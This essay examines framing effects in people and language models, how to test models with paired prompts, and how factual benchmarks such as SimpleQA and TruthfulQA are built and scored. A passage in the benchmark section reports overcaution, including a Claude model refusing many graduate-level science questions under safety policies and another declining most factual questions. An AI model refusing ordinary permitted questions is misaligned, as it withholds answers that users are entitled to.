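The disease problem is more complicated than the glass of water example because it offers two options, and the wording changes in both. Sher and McKenzie call their evidence on it preliminary. They showed people the full consequences of each programme, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the safe programme, 81% described it by the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member considers the two preferences equally likely, hearing the safe programme described by lives saved should raise the probability that the speaker favours it to 63%, and hearing it described by deaths should lower that probability to 27%, so the wording contains an implicit recommendation. But most participants described the gamble in a mixture of lives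 saved and lives lost, so the experiment does not show what a speaker conveys by describing both programmes only in lives saved or only in deaths, as the original problem does.

The psychologist David Mandel raised a different objection, proposing that many people read "200" in the disease problem as "at least 200". *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* notes that "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, while the description of the gamble covers both outcomes. If people expect the safe programme to save slightly more than 200, say 250, it is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If they read "400 people will die" as "at least 400" and expect 450 deaths, the safe programme saves only 150, and the gamble is better. Preferring the safe programme in the first version and the gamble in the second would then be sensible.

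If the numbers are read as "at least", the two wordings are not logically equivalent. If 300 people survive, "at least 200 will be saved" is true and "at least 400 will die" is false. Fisher (2020) argues more generally in *Framing Effects and Context in Language Comprehension* that audiences may be responding to real differences in meaning rather than reasoning badly.

Mandel tested the idea by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly 200" and "exactly 400", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. With only about 38 people in each group, however, a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. In *Exactly* (2013), Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong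 framing effect despite the added word. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years, and in the two most recent years 63% of students chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved and 25% when they read about deaths. Mandel published a reply disputing their conclusions.

In another experiment, Mandel asked people how they had understood the numbers. He found a framing effect among those who had read them as minimums but none among those who had read them as exact. This suggests that the effect depends on how people read the numbers, but he did not assign the readings at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

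People who read "200" as "at least 200" are not just being careless, according to *When Half Is at Least 50%* (Mandel and Kelly, 2024). Participants read a forecast about 1,000 civilians in a war zone, such as "It is likely that half of these civilians will survive", and estimated how many would survive. Other versions replaced "survive" with "die" or "likely" with "unlikely". If "half" means exactly half, the choice between "survive" and "die" should not affect the estimates. If it means at least half, people should expect more than 500 survivors when told that half are likely to survive and fewer than 500 when told that half are likely to die, and "unlikely" should reverse the pattern. In three experiments with about 2,100 people in total, the estimates followed the "at least" pattern. People who answered this way were no more likely than others to give incoherent probabilities, and in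 two of the experiments they were better with numbers.

A more thorough remedy than adding "exactly" is to spell out what happens to everyone. If 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, and 600 are at risk, "at least" has no room to operate. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, did this with 1,697 American adults. Each of them answered four questions, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. DeKay also varied which consequences the descriptions mentioned:

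| What the descriptions mentioned | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version: one side of the safe option, both sides of the gamble | 23.8% | 47.5% | +23.7 points |
| Both sides of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% | +9.9 points |
| Gain wording: good side of the safe option, bad side of the gamble. Loss wording: the opposite | 11.3% | 82.3% | +71.0 points |
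| Gain wording: bad side of the safe option, good side of the gamble. Loss wording: the opposite | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 points |

Choices depended more on which facts the descriptions left out than on whether the outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Changing the omissions could triple the usual framing effect or reverse it. When the descriptions were complete, the effect shrank by more than half, to about ten points. Most earlier studies had found no effect with complete descriptions, but they generally had fewer than 100 participants for that comparison and could easily have missed an effect this small.

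DeKay's study is the best evidence here on the disease problem, and it counts against both simple positions. Much of the classic effect comes from incomplete descriptions, so the original problem does not cleanly test whether people treat equivalent options alike. But reading the stated numbers as minimums cannot explain the rest of the effect. DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", which would make the remaining effect a matter of tone. Information leakage could also contribute, because a speaker who gives all the numbers still has to choose whether to talk about rescue or death.

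### What "probable" conveys in the Linda problem

The dispute over the Linda problem is about what the question conveys, since everyone agrees that its two options differ in meaning. In 1999 Hertwig and Gigerenzer extended Gigerenzer's earlier objection with a principle from the philosopher Paul Grice: listeners assume that what a speaker tells them is relevant. If "probable" has its mathematical meaning, the description of Linda is irrelevant, because the conjunction rule holds whatever she was like as a student. A participant who assumes the description is relevant may therefore take "probable" to mean something closer to "plausible". When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people to paraphrase the word, most gave non-mathematical meanings. Asking for frequencies removed most of the ambiguity.

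On one such reading, the question is which option the description supports more strongly. This can reverse the answer. Suppose 2% of women are bank tellers and 0.4% are feminist bank tellers, and that Linda's description fits 10% of all women, 5% of bank tellers and 20% of feminist bank tellers. Learning that a woman fits the description then halves the probability that she is a bank teller, from 2% to 1%, and doubles the probability that she is a feminist bank teller, from 0.4% to 0.8%. "Bank teller" is still more probable, but the description supports only "feminist bank teller", so someone who understood the question this way would be right to choose it.

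The meaning of "and" also varies more in English than in logic. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" goes to anyone who is a friend or a colleague, so here "and" makes the group larger.

These readings do not easily explain why, in Kahneman and Tversky's study, students asked about feminist bank tellers gave far higher numbers than a separate group asked about bank tellers. Someone defending the leakage explanation could reply that students took the question about feminist bank tellers as a hint that there are quite a few of them. That hint would have to be very strong to explain the result. A tester could check by asking about a category that the description does not bring to mind, such as bank tellers who own a bicycle.

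### Framing effects without new information

Sher and McKenzie defend people who learn something from the wording. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a framing effect can be rational even in someone who knows that both descriptions apply to the same act. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis or abandon his fleet. He might prefer following Artemis's will to failing his fleet, and prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, although he knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter. Each description draws attention to something that matters but leaves something else out.

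Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, calls Bermúdez's case original but unconvincing. He objects that Bermúdez gives only passing attention to whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent, which they sometimes are not. Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, agrees with Bermúdez that preferences may rationally change with the description, but his reason is closer to Sher and McKenzie's. He argues that a frame can act as implicit testimony, which it is reasonable to take into account.

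Bermúdez's argument is most persuasive for descriptions such as "murder", which add a moral judgement to the facts. It gives testers a good reason to keep such words out of paired prompts. It is less persuasive for the disease problem, because it is hard to name a consideration that a reader who knows 600 people are at risk could overlook until told that "400 people will die".

People often know that two descriptions are equivalent and still feel drawn to a different answer for each, however, and information leakage does not explain this well. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Joshua Knobe (2025) reports having three intuitions about the disease problem at once: that the safe option is right in the first version, that the gamble is right in the second, and that the right answer cannot differ between them. Knobe compares them to a visual illusion that persists after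 one knows about it. Someone who can see both versions has nothing left to infer from a speaker's choice between them. One philosopher's introspection is weak evidence, but it suggests that such inferences do not fully explain framing effects.

### What carries over to language models

A language model learns from text by people who chose their words in the ways that Sher and McKenzie measured. It may have learned that writers tend to mention death rates when deaths are unusually common, or only that the word "die" tends to appear near unfavourable verdicts. Either would lead it to rate a treatment lower when told that "15% of patients die within five years" than when told that "85% survive". A tester could not tell from this shift alone whether the model had made a sound inference or relied on a surface association.

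In a test, a script usually sends both wordings, so neither wording carries extra information about the treatment. The model has no access to this fact unless the prompt states it. In ordinary use, a person picks the words and may have a reason for them. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* distinguishes errors, which violate a rational norm in a contrived experiment, from mistakes, which happen under natural conditions and have consequences. A model that infers something about the treatment from a script's wording may be making an error without being prone to mistakes. But users do not always choose their words. If a clerk copies "15% die" from a form that reports every treatment that way, the same inference will mislead the model in real use.

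To separate the two explanations, a tester has to change how informative the wording is while keeping the wording itself the same. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025) did this with 1,211 people in six preregistered experiments. With a language model, the simplest way is to state in both prompts the fact that the wording might otherwise hint at, such as that 70% of patients survive five years on the usual treatment. The shift should then shrink or vanish if the model had been inferring the typical rate from the wording, but stay about the same if it had been reacting to the word "die".

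People have passed a test of this kind. Sher and McKenzie describe experiments by McKenzie and Laurie Mikkelsen in which participants judged evidence for a link between genes and personality. Some were given the hypothesis "if a person has personality type Y, then he/she has genotype B". Others were given its logical equivalent, that anyone with genotype A has personality type X. Both groups saw the same two people, one with A and X and the other with B and Y, and most judged the person with the features named in their hypothesis to be the stronger evidence. That is reasonable if hypotheses usually mention rare things, because two rare features occurring together is stronger evidence of a link than two common ones. When the hypotheses concerned real conditions, such as HIV infection, and the experimenters reminded participants which events were rare, the effect of the wording virtually disappeared.

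If the shift persists after the fact is added, association may still not be the cause. The wording may have revealed the speaker's opinion, as it did with the research team, and stating the typical survival rate does not remove that implied recommendation. The model may also have ignored the added sentence, which the tester can check by asking it for the typical rate.

For a sharper contrast, both prompts could reverse the usual signal by stating that this hospital reports death rates only for treatments that do better than average, and survival rates only for those that do worse. A model that reasons from the speaker's choice of wording should then prefer the treatment described with "15% die", while a model that only reacts to unpleasant words should still prefer the one described with "85% survive". A reversal would show that the model can draw such inferences when a prompt states the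 rule. It would not show that an inference caused the original shift, so the tester also needs the result from prompts that add the typical rate.

The method of Leong and colleagues also works for language models. The tester can ask the model for the typical survival rate under each wording, in separate conversations, and then supply those estimates in new conversations that describe the treatment both ways. If the model gives the same estimate under both wordings but still rates the treatment differently, an inference about the typical rate is probably not the cause. If the estimates differ, and supplying them reproduces the shift in ratings, such an inference is enough to explain the shift. It may still not be the actual cause, because the model's ratings may not depend on the estimate it states.

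Even a model that passes all these checks may infer too much from a wording. Sher and McKenzie's die-rollers named black 83% of the time when it was the rare colour and 36% of the time when it was not. With nothing else to go on, a model told that a roller named black should be about 70% confident that black was the rare colour. A model that was 95% confident would be reasoning in the right direction but would be overconfident by 25 points. Detecting this error requires figures on how often real speakers choose each wording, and nobody has collected them for most of the pairs used in bias tests.

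## What a factual benchmark measures that a bias test does not

Framing problems are hard to interpret partly because it is unclear what a question implies. People who write factual benchmarks try to avoid this by asking only for facts that someone can look up and wording each question so that only one answer fits. The score then measures how often a model is right. Comparing two of the model's answers cannot measure this, although it can sometimes set an upper limit on it.

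### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a set of 4,326 short questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* that OpenAI hired people to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. For example, they had to ask which city or which company Barack and Michelle Obama met in, rather than where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

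The questions also had to be difficult. The writer of each question looked at four answers to it from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one answer was wrong. A SimpleQA score therefore does not estimate how many ordinary factual questions a model would get right.

To check the answer key, OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader, itself a language model, marked 56 answers wrong. OpenAI's researchers reviewed these and found that 15 were correct and 13 were the person's mistakes. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions, such as reputable sources disagreeing about when Richard Nixon retired from the naval reserve. With faults in about 3% of the questions, a difference between scores of 97% and 99% would mean very little.

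The grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and a reply that names both the right footballer and a wrong one counts as incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. The best model they tested in 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 38.2%.

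### The verified version

SimpleQA had more faults than this check suggested. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 SimpleQA questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and that about a third of all answers were dates. The answer key could also be far too strict. On a question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the grader rejected an answer that was off by 46 visitors out of 2.1 million.

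Haas and colleagues at Google cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source page, questions whose sources disagreed irreconcilably, and questions whose source websites restrict how AI companies use their pages. They also gave many numerical answers an acceptable range.

Correcting the answer key raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, from 54.0% to 58.4%. The researchers then removed 73 questions that several leading models all got right, and the score fell to 55.6%. The model did not change, so a benchmark score depends on the selection of questions as well as the model.

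SimpleQA Verified tests memory. Models that can use tools such as web search get nearly everything right, according to Haas and colleagues. The benchmark does not distinguish facts that a model never learned from facts that it learned but failed to recall. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) concludes that leading models have encoded nearly all the facts they were tested on but have trouble recalling many of them. If recall depends on how a question is worded, paired prompts could reveal some of these failures.

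### How to score "I don't know"

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly in 2024, almost ten points less than GPT-4o. But it declined to answer 35% of the questions and got 36.1% wrong, while GPT-4o attempted nearly all of them and got 60.8% wrong. Which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

The F-score is an attempt at a compromise. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this simplifies to

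F = 2C / (N + A)

Attempting one more question, with probability p of being right, adds an average of 2p to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator. This raises the expected F-score whenever p is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any extra guess with more than a 19.2% chance of being right would have raised its expected score.

Wei and colleagues also describe a scoring rule that discourages guessing. A correct answer scores one point, declining to answer scores zero, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. With that penalty, none of the models they tested would have scored above zero.

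Models can differ more in their willingness to guess than in what they know. Epoch AI, which runs the *SimpleQA Verified* benchmark independently, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 it began telling models that this was "a guessing game, not a test", and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. On a different set of factual questions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.1% and the later Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) attributes the lower scores of later Opus models to more frequent refusals, not to a loss of knowledge.

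A model may also refuse for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which Anthropic's safety policies led Claude Fable 5 to refuse many graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the refused questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted the refusals as failures.

### Where current models stand

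Scores have risen substantially since 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro achieved 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Progress has been faster still on AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing and so encourage overconfidence. Their score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the test came out in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

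Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and gave partial answers or none to the other 9%. The comparison with 2025 probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

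Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2's rate, based on the figures above, is more than half. A version of Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%, and a small model called LFM3-1.7B had the third lowest, 8%. A model that knows very little can get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate needs to be read together with accuracy.

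An answer key also lets researchers check whether a model is overconfident. Wei and colleagues found that the models of 2024 consistently overstated their confidence. Paired prompts can show that a model's confidence changes with the wording, but not which level of confidence is justified.

### TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misconceptions

TruthfulQA is a hybrid of the two methods. It has an answer key, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) chose its 817 questions because some people believe false answers to them. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. A model trained to imitate human writing might reply that you will have seven years of bad luck, as the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 did. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on that model, discarded those it consistently got right, and kept 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on it.

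The best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, the reverse of the usual pattern. Lin and colleagues' explanation was that larger models are better at imitating what people write, including their superstitions.

But the style of the questions might have confused the larger models. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these versions, which makes confusion an unlikely explanation. Although the questions come in pairs, as in a paired-prompt test, changing the words also changed the correct answer, so the comparison measures accuracy on two sets of questions rather than a shift in the models' answers.

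TruthfulQA measures a model's tendency toward particular false beliefs, which ordinary benchmarks are not designed to detect. Because of this focus, its score is a poor guide to the model's accuracy on other subjects.

TruthfulQA counts a reply as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a program that always replied "No comment" would score 100%. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also measured whether answers were informative. The best model gave answers that were both true and informative to only 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person tested. By 2025, Haas and colleagues were listing TruthfulQA among the tests that had become so easy that they no longer separated leading models.

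### The two methods compared

| | Accuracy benchmark | Paired prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the standard | An answer key based on evidence about the world | A norm that the feature under test should make no difference |
| Unit of measurement | One question | Two versions of one question |
| Best score | 100%: every answer matches the key | A shift of zero: the feature has no average effect, though every answer may be wrong |
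| Declining to answer | Counts as a failure, as neutral, or as better than an error, depending on the scoring rule | Has no value in the shift, and leaving it out can create or hide one |
| Saturation | Scores approach 100%, or the limit set by faults in the key | Shifts become too small to distinguish from random variation |
| Contamination | Usually raises the score | Can reproduce a famous bias or hide it |

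The two methods differ partly because they developed in different fields. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, observe that psychological tests start from a definition of the trait to be measured, while AI benchmarks usually start from a collection of tasks and report an average. That average is enough to rank models on those tasks, but it gives little reason to expect the same ranking on others.

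Non-answers can distort a measured shift even if the model never switches between yes and no. Suppose a model answers yes to 60 of 100 questions under the control wording and no to the rest. Under the treatment wording, it declines 30 of the questions it had answered yes to and repeats its other answers. If the tester leaves out the refusals, the share of yeses falls from 60% to 43% (30 out of 70), a shift of minus 17 points. Reporting yes, no and declined separately is better.

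Saturation also calls for different remedies in the two kinds of test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that models are improving faster than the tests built to measure them, and benchmark makers respond by writing harder questions or dropping easy ones. When a bias test shows no shift, the tester can try a stronger trigger, such as a more extreme anchor. If that also has no effect, the model may have become resistant to the bias, or it may be giving the same answer for some trivial reason.

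### What contamination does

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or published discussion of them, in a model's training data. According to Ye and colleagues, a contaminated model may get an inflated score or reproduce what it has memorised. On a factual benchmark, reproducing memorised text usually inflates the score, because the text contains the right answer. The model can then state the facts in the test correctly, but a tester would be wrong to infer that it is equally accurate on similar facts.

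Epoch AI suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on SimpleQA Verified. A tester can look for contamination by keeping some questions private and comparing scores on the public and private questions. Artificial Analysis found that the net scores of 86 models averaged 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones, so publishing the questions had not given models a general advantage.

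Seeing a problem in training has a less predictable effect on bias tests than on factual benchmarks, because it can make a model look either more or less biased. Many texts about the disease problem report that people's choices reversed when the wording changed. A model that has learned this pattern may reproduce it without being sensitive to framing in general. The same texts usually explain that the two versions are equivalent. A model that has learned the explanation may answer consistently, but still be swayed by the wording of an unfamiliar choice about flood insurance. A result on a famous problem, whether or not it shows a framing effect, is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer new ones.

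### Two trivial responders

Two programs with no factual knowledge show how little can be learned from an accuracy score or a bias score alone. One always answers yes, and the other tosses a coin. For comparison, the table also includes a program that always answers correctly and one that answers yes when the suspected trigger is present and no when it is absent. Each program answers 100 yes/no questions in a control and a treatment version, and the correct answer is yes for half of the questions.

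| Responder | Accuracy | Average shift | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% on average | 0 on average | 50% on average |
| Knows every answer | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Follows the trigger | 50% | 100 points | 100% |

If a tester measures only consistency, a program that always says yes looks as good as one that knows everything. Checking their answers against a key shows the difference. On questions without multiple-choice options, such as those in SimpleQA, a program that always gave the same answer would score close to zero.

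Accuracy does not distinguish the first program from the last, although one ignores the trigger and the other ignores everything else.

When a program answers by coin toss, its changes of answer cancel out in the average shift, but they show up in a count of the pairs it answered differently. Random answers are less consistent when there are more options, and a program that picks at random among four gives different answers to three pairs in four. The coin-tossing program may also appear biased in a single run. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the shift is about seven percentage points, so roughly one run in three would show a larger shift than that in either direction. Some large bias tests include a random responder as a baseline, and other tests score accuracy and consistency on the same questions.

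### What a pair can show without a key

Inconsistent answers do put a limit on accuracy, even if nobody knows the correct answers. Suppose a tester asks N questions in two versions each, and the correct answer to a question is the same in both. The model gives different answers in a share d of the pairs. Two different answers cannot both be correct, so each of these dN pairs contains at most one correct answer. Each of the other (1 − d)N pairs contains at most two. Of the 2N answers, at most 2(1 − d)N + dN are correct, which equals (2 − d)N. Dividing by 2N gives

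average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

If the model gives different answers in 40 of 100 pairs, the share of pairs with different answers, d, is 0.4. Those 40 pairs contain at most 40 correct answers, and the other 60 contain at most 120. At most 160 of the 200 answers are therefore correct, or 80%, and the model answered at most 60 questions correctly in both versions.

The same reasoning works for more than two versions of a question. If a model answers five wordings of a question, giving one answer three times and two other answers once each, at most three of the five replies can be correct. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of replies that give the most common answer, averaged over all questions.

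For yes/no questions, average accuracy also has a lower limit. When the model says yes to one version and no to the other, exactly one answer is correct, so average accuracy is at least d/2. With d = 0.4, it lies between 20% and 80%. A tester who has only the average shift can still use the upper limit, because the share of yeses can't shift by 40 percentage points unless at least 40% of the pairs have different answers.

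The limit applies only when the differing answers cannot both be correct. In the experiment with repeated requests about Richard Feynman, some replies gave his birthplace as Queens and others as New York City, and both are true. The limit also holds whatever caused the disagreement. If the model would have changed 40% of its answers when asked the identical question twice, the errors are real, but the change of wording did not cause them.

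A false belief that a model has learned well can be very stable, so answers that agree across wordings are not necessarily correct. A model that gives the same wrong birth year under every wording has d = 0 and an accuracy of zero. Lin and colleagues found something similar when they paraphrased the TruthfulQA questions. Scores hardly changed, and the largest models still did worse than smaller ones.

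This limit on accuracy does not apply to preferences. In the disease problem, support for the safe programme was 50 percentage points lower when the description mentioned deaths. Neither programme is the correct choice for everyone, so the choices cannot be scored for accuracy. If one programme were objectively correct, at most 75% of the choices, averaged over the two equally weighted versions, could have been right.

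## Experiments that give models the classic human problems

Researchers first tested language models for human biases by giving them problems that people get wrong. The early studies were small and tested models that are now obsolete. Two larger studies from 2026 asked models to choose between options with different risks and included human participants for comparison.

### The first studies

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 12 well-known problems. Six replies were correct and the other six were mistakes that people commonly make, so by the paper's generous standard all 12 were human-like. GPT-3 made the usual mistake on the Linda problem, but it solved the Wason selection task, which most people fail. In this task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the model must say which ones to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel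 on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. But GPT-3 chose A and K when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in the order 4, 7, A, K.

They also examined GPT-3's choice probabilities on pairs of gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had used to identify six biases. The model showed three of them, including a preference that changed between gains and losses.

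For *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard in March 2023 and again in August, when they added GPT-4. In its first test, each chatbot chose one programme in the disease problem when the wording mentioned lives saved and the other when it mentioned deaths. In August, Bard chose the same programme under both wordings. ChatGPT-3.5 answered a question about mammograms correctly in March but incorrectly in August, while Bard did the reverse.

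In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave OpenAI's models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Among the models before ChatGPT, larger ones gave that answer more often. The ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly, even when they could not write out their reasoning first.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 12 tasks, ten times each. The same model often answered a task correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Most of the wrong answers differed from the ones people give. Typical faults were bad arithmetic, illogical steps, or sound reasoning followed by a final answer that didn't match it. The familiar human mistakes made up no more than about 37% of any model's errors. A tester who had only counted wrong answers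 could easily have concluded that these models had many human biases.

### Single runs and famous problems

One reply to each version of a problem is very weak evidence. Suppose a chatbot has the same framing effect as Tversky and Kahneman's students, choosing the safe programme 72% of the time when the wording mentions lives saved and 22% when it mentions deaths. It would choose the safe programme in the first version and the risky one in the second 56% of the time (0.72 × 0.78). A chatbot that chose at random would do so 25% of the time. All three of Talboy and Fuller's chatbots reversed their choice this way at first, which would happen one time in 64 if they chose at random, so the effect was probably real. But three pairs of replies are too few to measure its size, and Bard's later consistency may have been luck.

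With only one problem per bias, the result also depends heavily on how the tester reads that problem. For anchoring, Talboy and Fuller asked about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Bard answered 28%, the share of UN members that are African, which is what Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had estimated. Talboy and Fuller called this answer false because they took the question to mean the share of African countries that are members, which is 100%. They also used only one anchor, so they had no second set of answers from which to calculate a shift.

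Another problem is that a model may have read about a well-known test in training. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found some direct signs of this. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show with three doors, in nine of ten runs of the classic version but in no runs of a rewritten version that people find easier. Rewriting helped the models on only one of the three tasks that were rewritten, possibly because the models knew the originals. However, recognizing a problem did not guarantee a right answer.

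### Twenty models choose between gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, avoided several of these weaknesses. They tested 20 models and 360 American adults on gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them:

| | Option A | Option B | Average payoff, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| Pair 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
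| Pair 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

The amounts were winnings in half of the questions and losses in the other half. Ge and colleagues also swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They sent each of the resulting 324 questions to each model ten times.

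The researchers' benchmark was an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to it, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are not built to reason at length, had correlations below 0.5. Neither group closely resembled the human participants, whose correlation with the benchmark was only 0.14. The researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from the benchmark, so that figure is not a fair measure of human rationality. Rationality also does not require matching the benchmark, since a cautious person may reasonably prefer a guaranteed 3,500 to a gamble with a higher average payoff.

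Option order is the study's cleanest comparison, because swapping A and B should not affect the choice. Reasoning models made almost the same choices in either order, while conversational models often changed theirs. The two groups still differed in this way when the prompt opened with different words.

Ge and colleagues report a similar split for gains and losses, with reasoning models insensitive to the framing and conversational models highly sensitive. Their test differs from the disease problem, where 200 people saved and 400 dead describe the same outcome. Winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes, and someone who wants the higher average payoff should switch options when winnings become losses. The researchers' score for frame consistency is therefore highest when a model is as likely to choose an option for winnings as to reject it for losses.

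The score has odd consequences in pair 2. Someone who always picks the higher average payoff gambles for winnings, accepts the certain loss, and gets full marks. So does someone who follows the textbook human pattern of taking the certain win but gambling to avoid a certain loss. A cautious person who takes the certain amount both times gets zero, although expected utility theory permits both choices. This may help explain why people seemed much less affected by framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues. Together with the correlations, the scores show that reasoning models usually switched when doing so gave the higher average payoff, but not that they would treat two descriptions of the same outcome alike.

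When a list of past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities, every leading model moved away from the benchmark, while people moved slightly towards it. The change was moderate for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones.

### Whether mathematical training explains the split

To find out why the groups differed, Ge and colleagues compared open models that come in two versions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was much closer to the benchmark than the conversational Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B were also closer than the conversational versions. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is the key difference.

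This is plausible, since finding the higher average payoff takes two multiplications and a comparison. But only Qwen2.5-Math specialises in mathematics. The other two are general reasoning models, so their results could come from training on other kinds of reasoning.

The developers of the Olmo models published versions from successive stages of training, and Ge and colleagues saw no systematic effect of the later stages. They suggest that the first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, may separate reasoning models from conversational ones. However, the conversational Olmo model began as a copy of the reasoning model taken after that stage, so it had already received reasoning training and still ended up in the conversational group. Such training is therefore not enough to keep a model in the reasoning group if later training teaches it to answer differently.

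Another possible cause is whether the model can reason before it answers. A reasoning model can work out both averages before it replies, even if the prompt asks for a single letter, while a conversational model has to produce the letter at once. The study also requested explanations, but its prompts asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the two orders separately. Conversational models often ended up further from the benchmark when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for a single sentence. A better test would ask one model the same questions with extended reasoning switched on and off.

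### Framing in six models

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a framing test closer to the disease problem. They wrote four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. Each put 600 units at risk, such as people or hectares of forest. The safe option saved a third of them for certain, and the risky option saved either all or none.

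In the original set, the outbreak and the fund always had gain wording, and the storm and the wildfire always had loss wording. A model that took more risks with forests than with people would have seemed to show a framing effect. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario, with the same facts in the opposite wording. They also had a language model write two paraphrases of each original, and checked that the numbers and the type of wording stayed the same.

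Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven cards with more information about the options, or none at all. The six models made 11,519 choices, from 30 runs of each combination with one run excluded.

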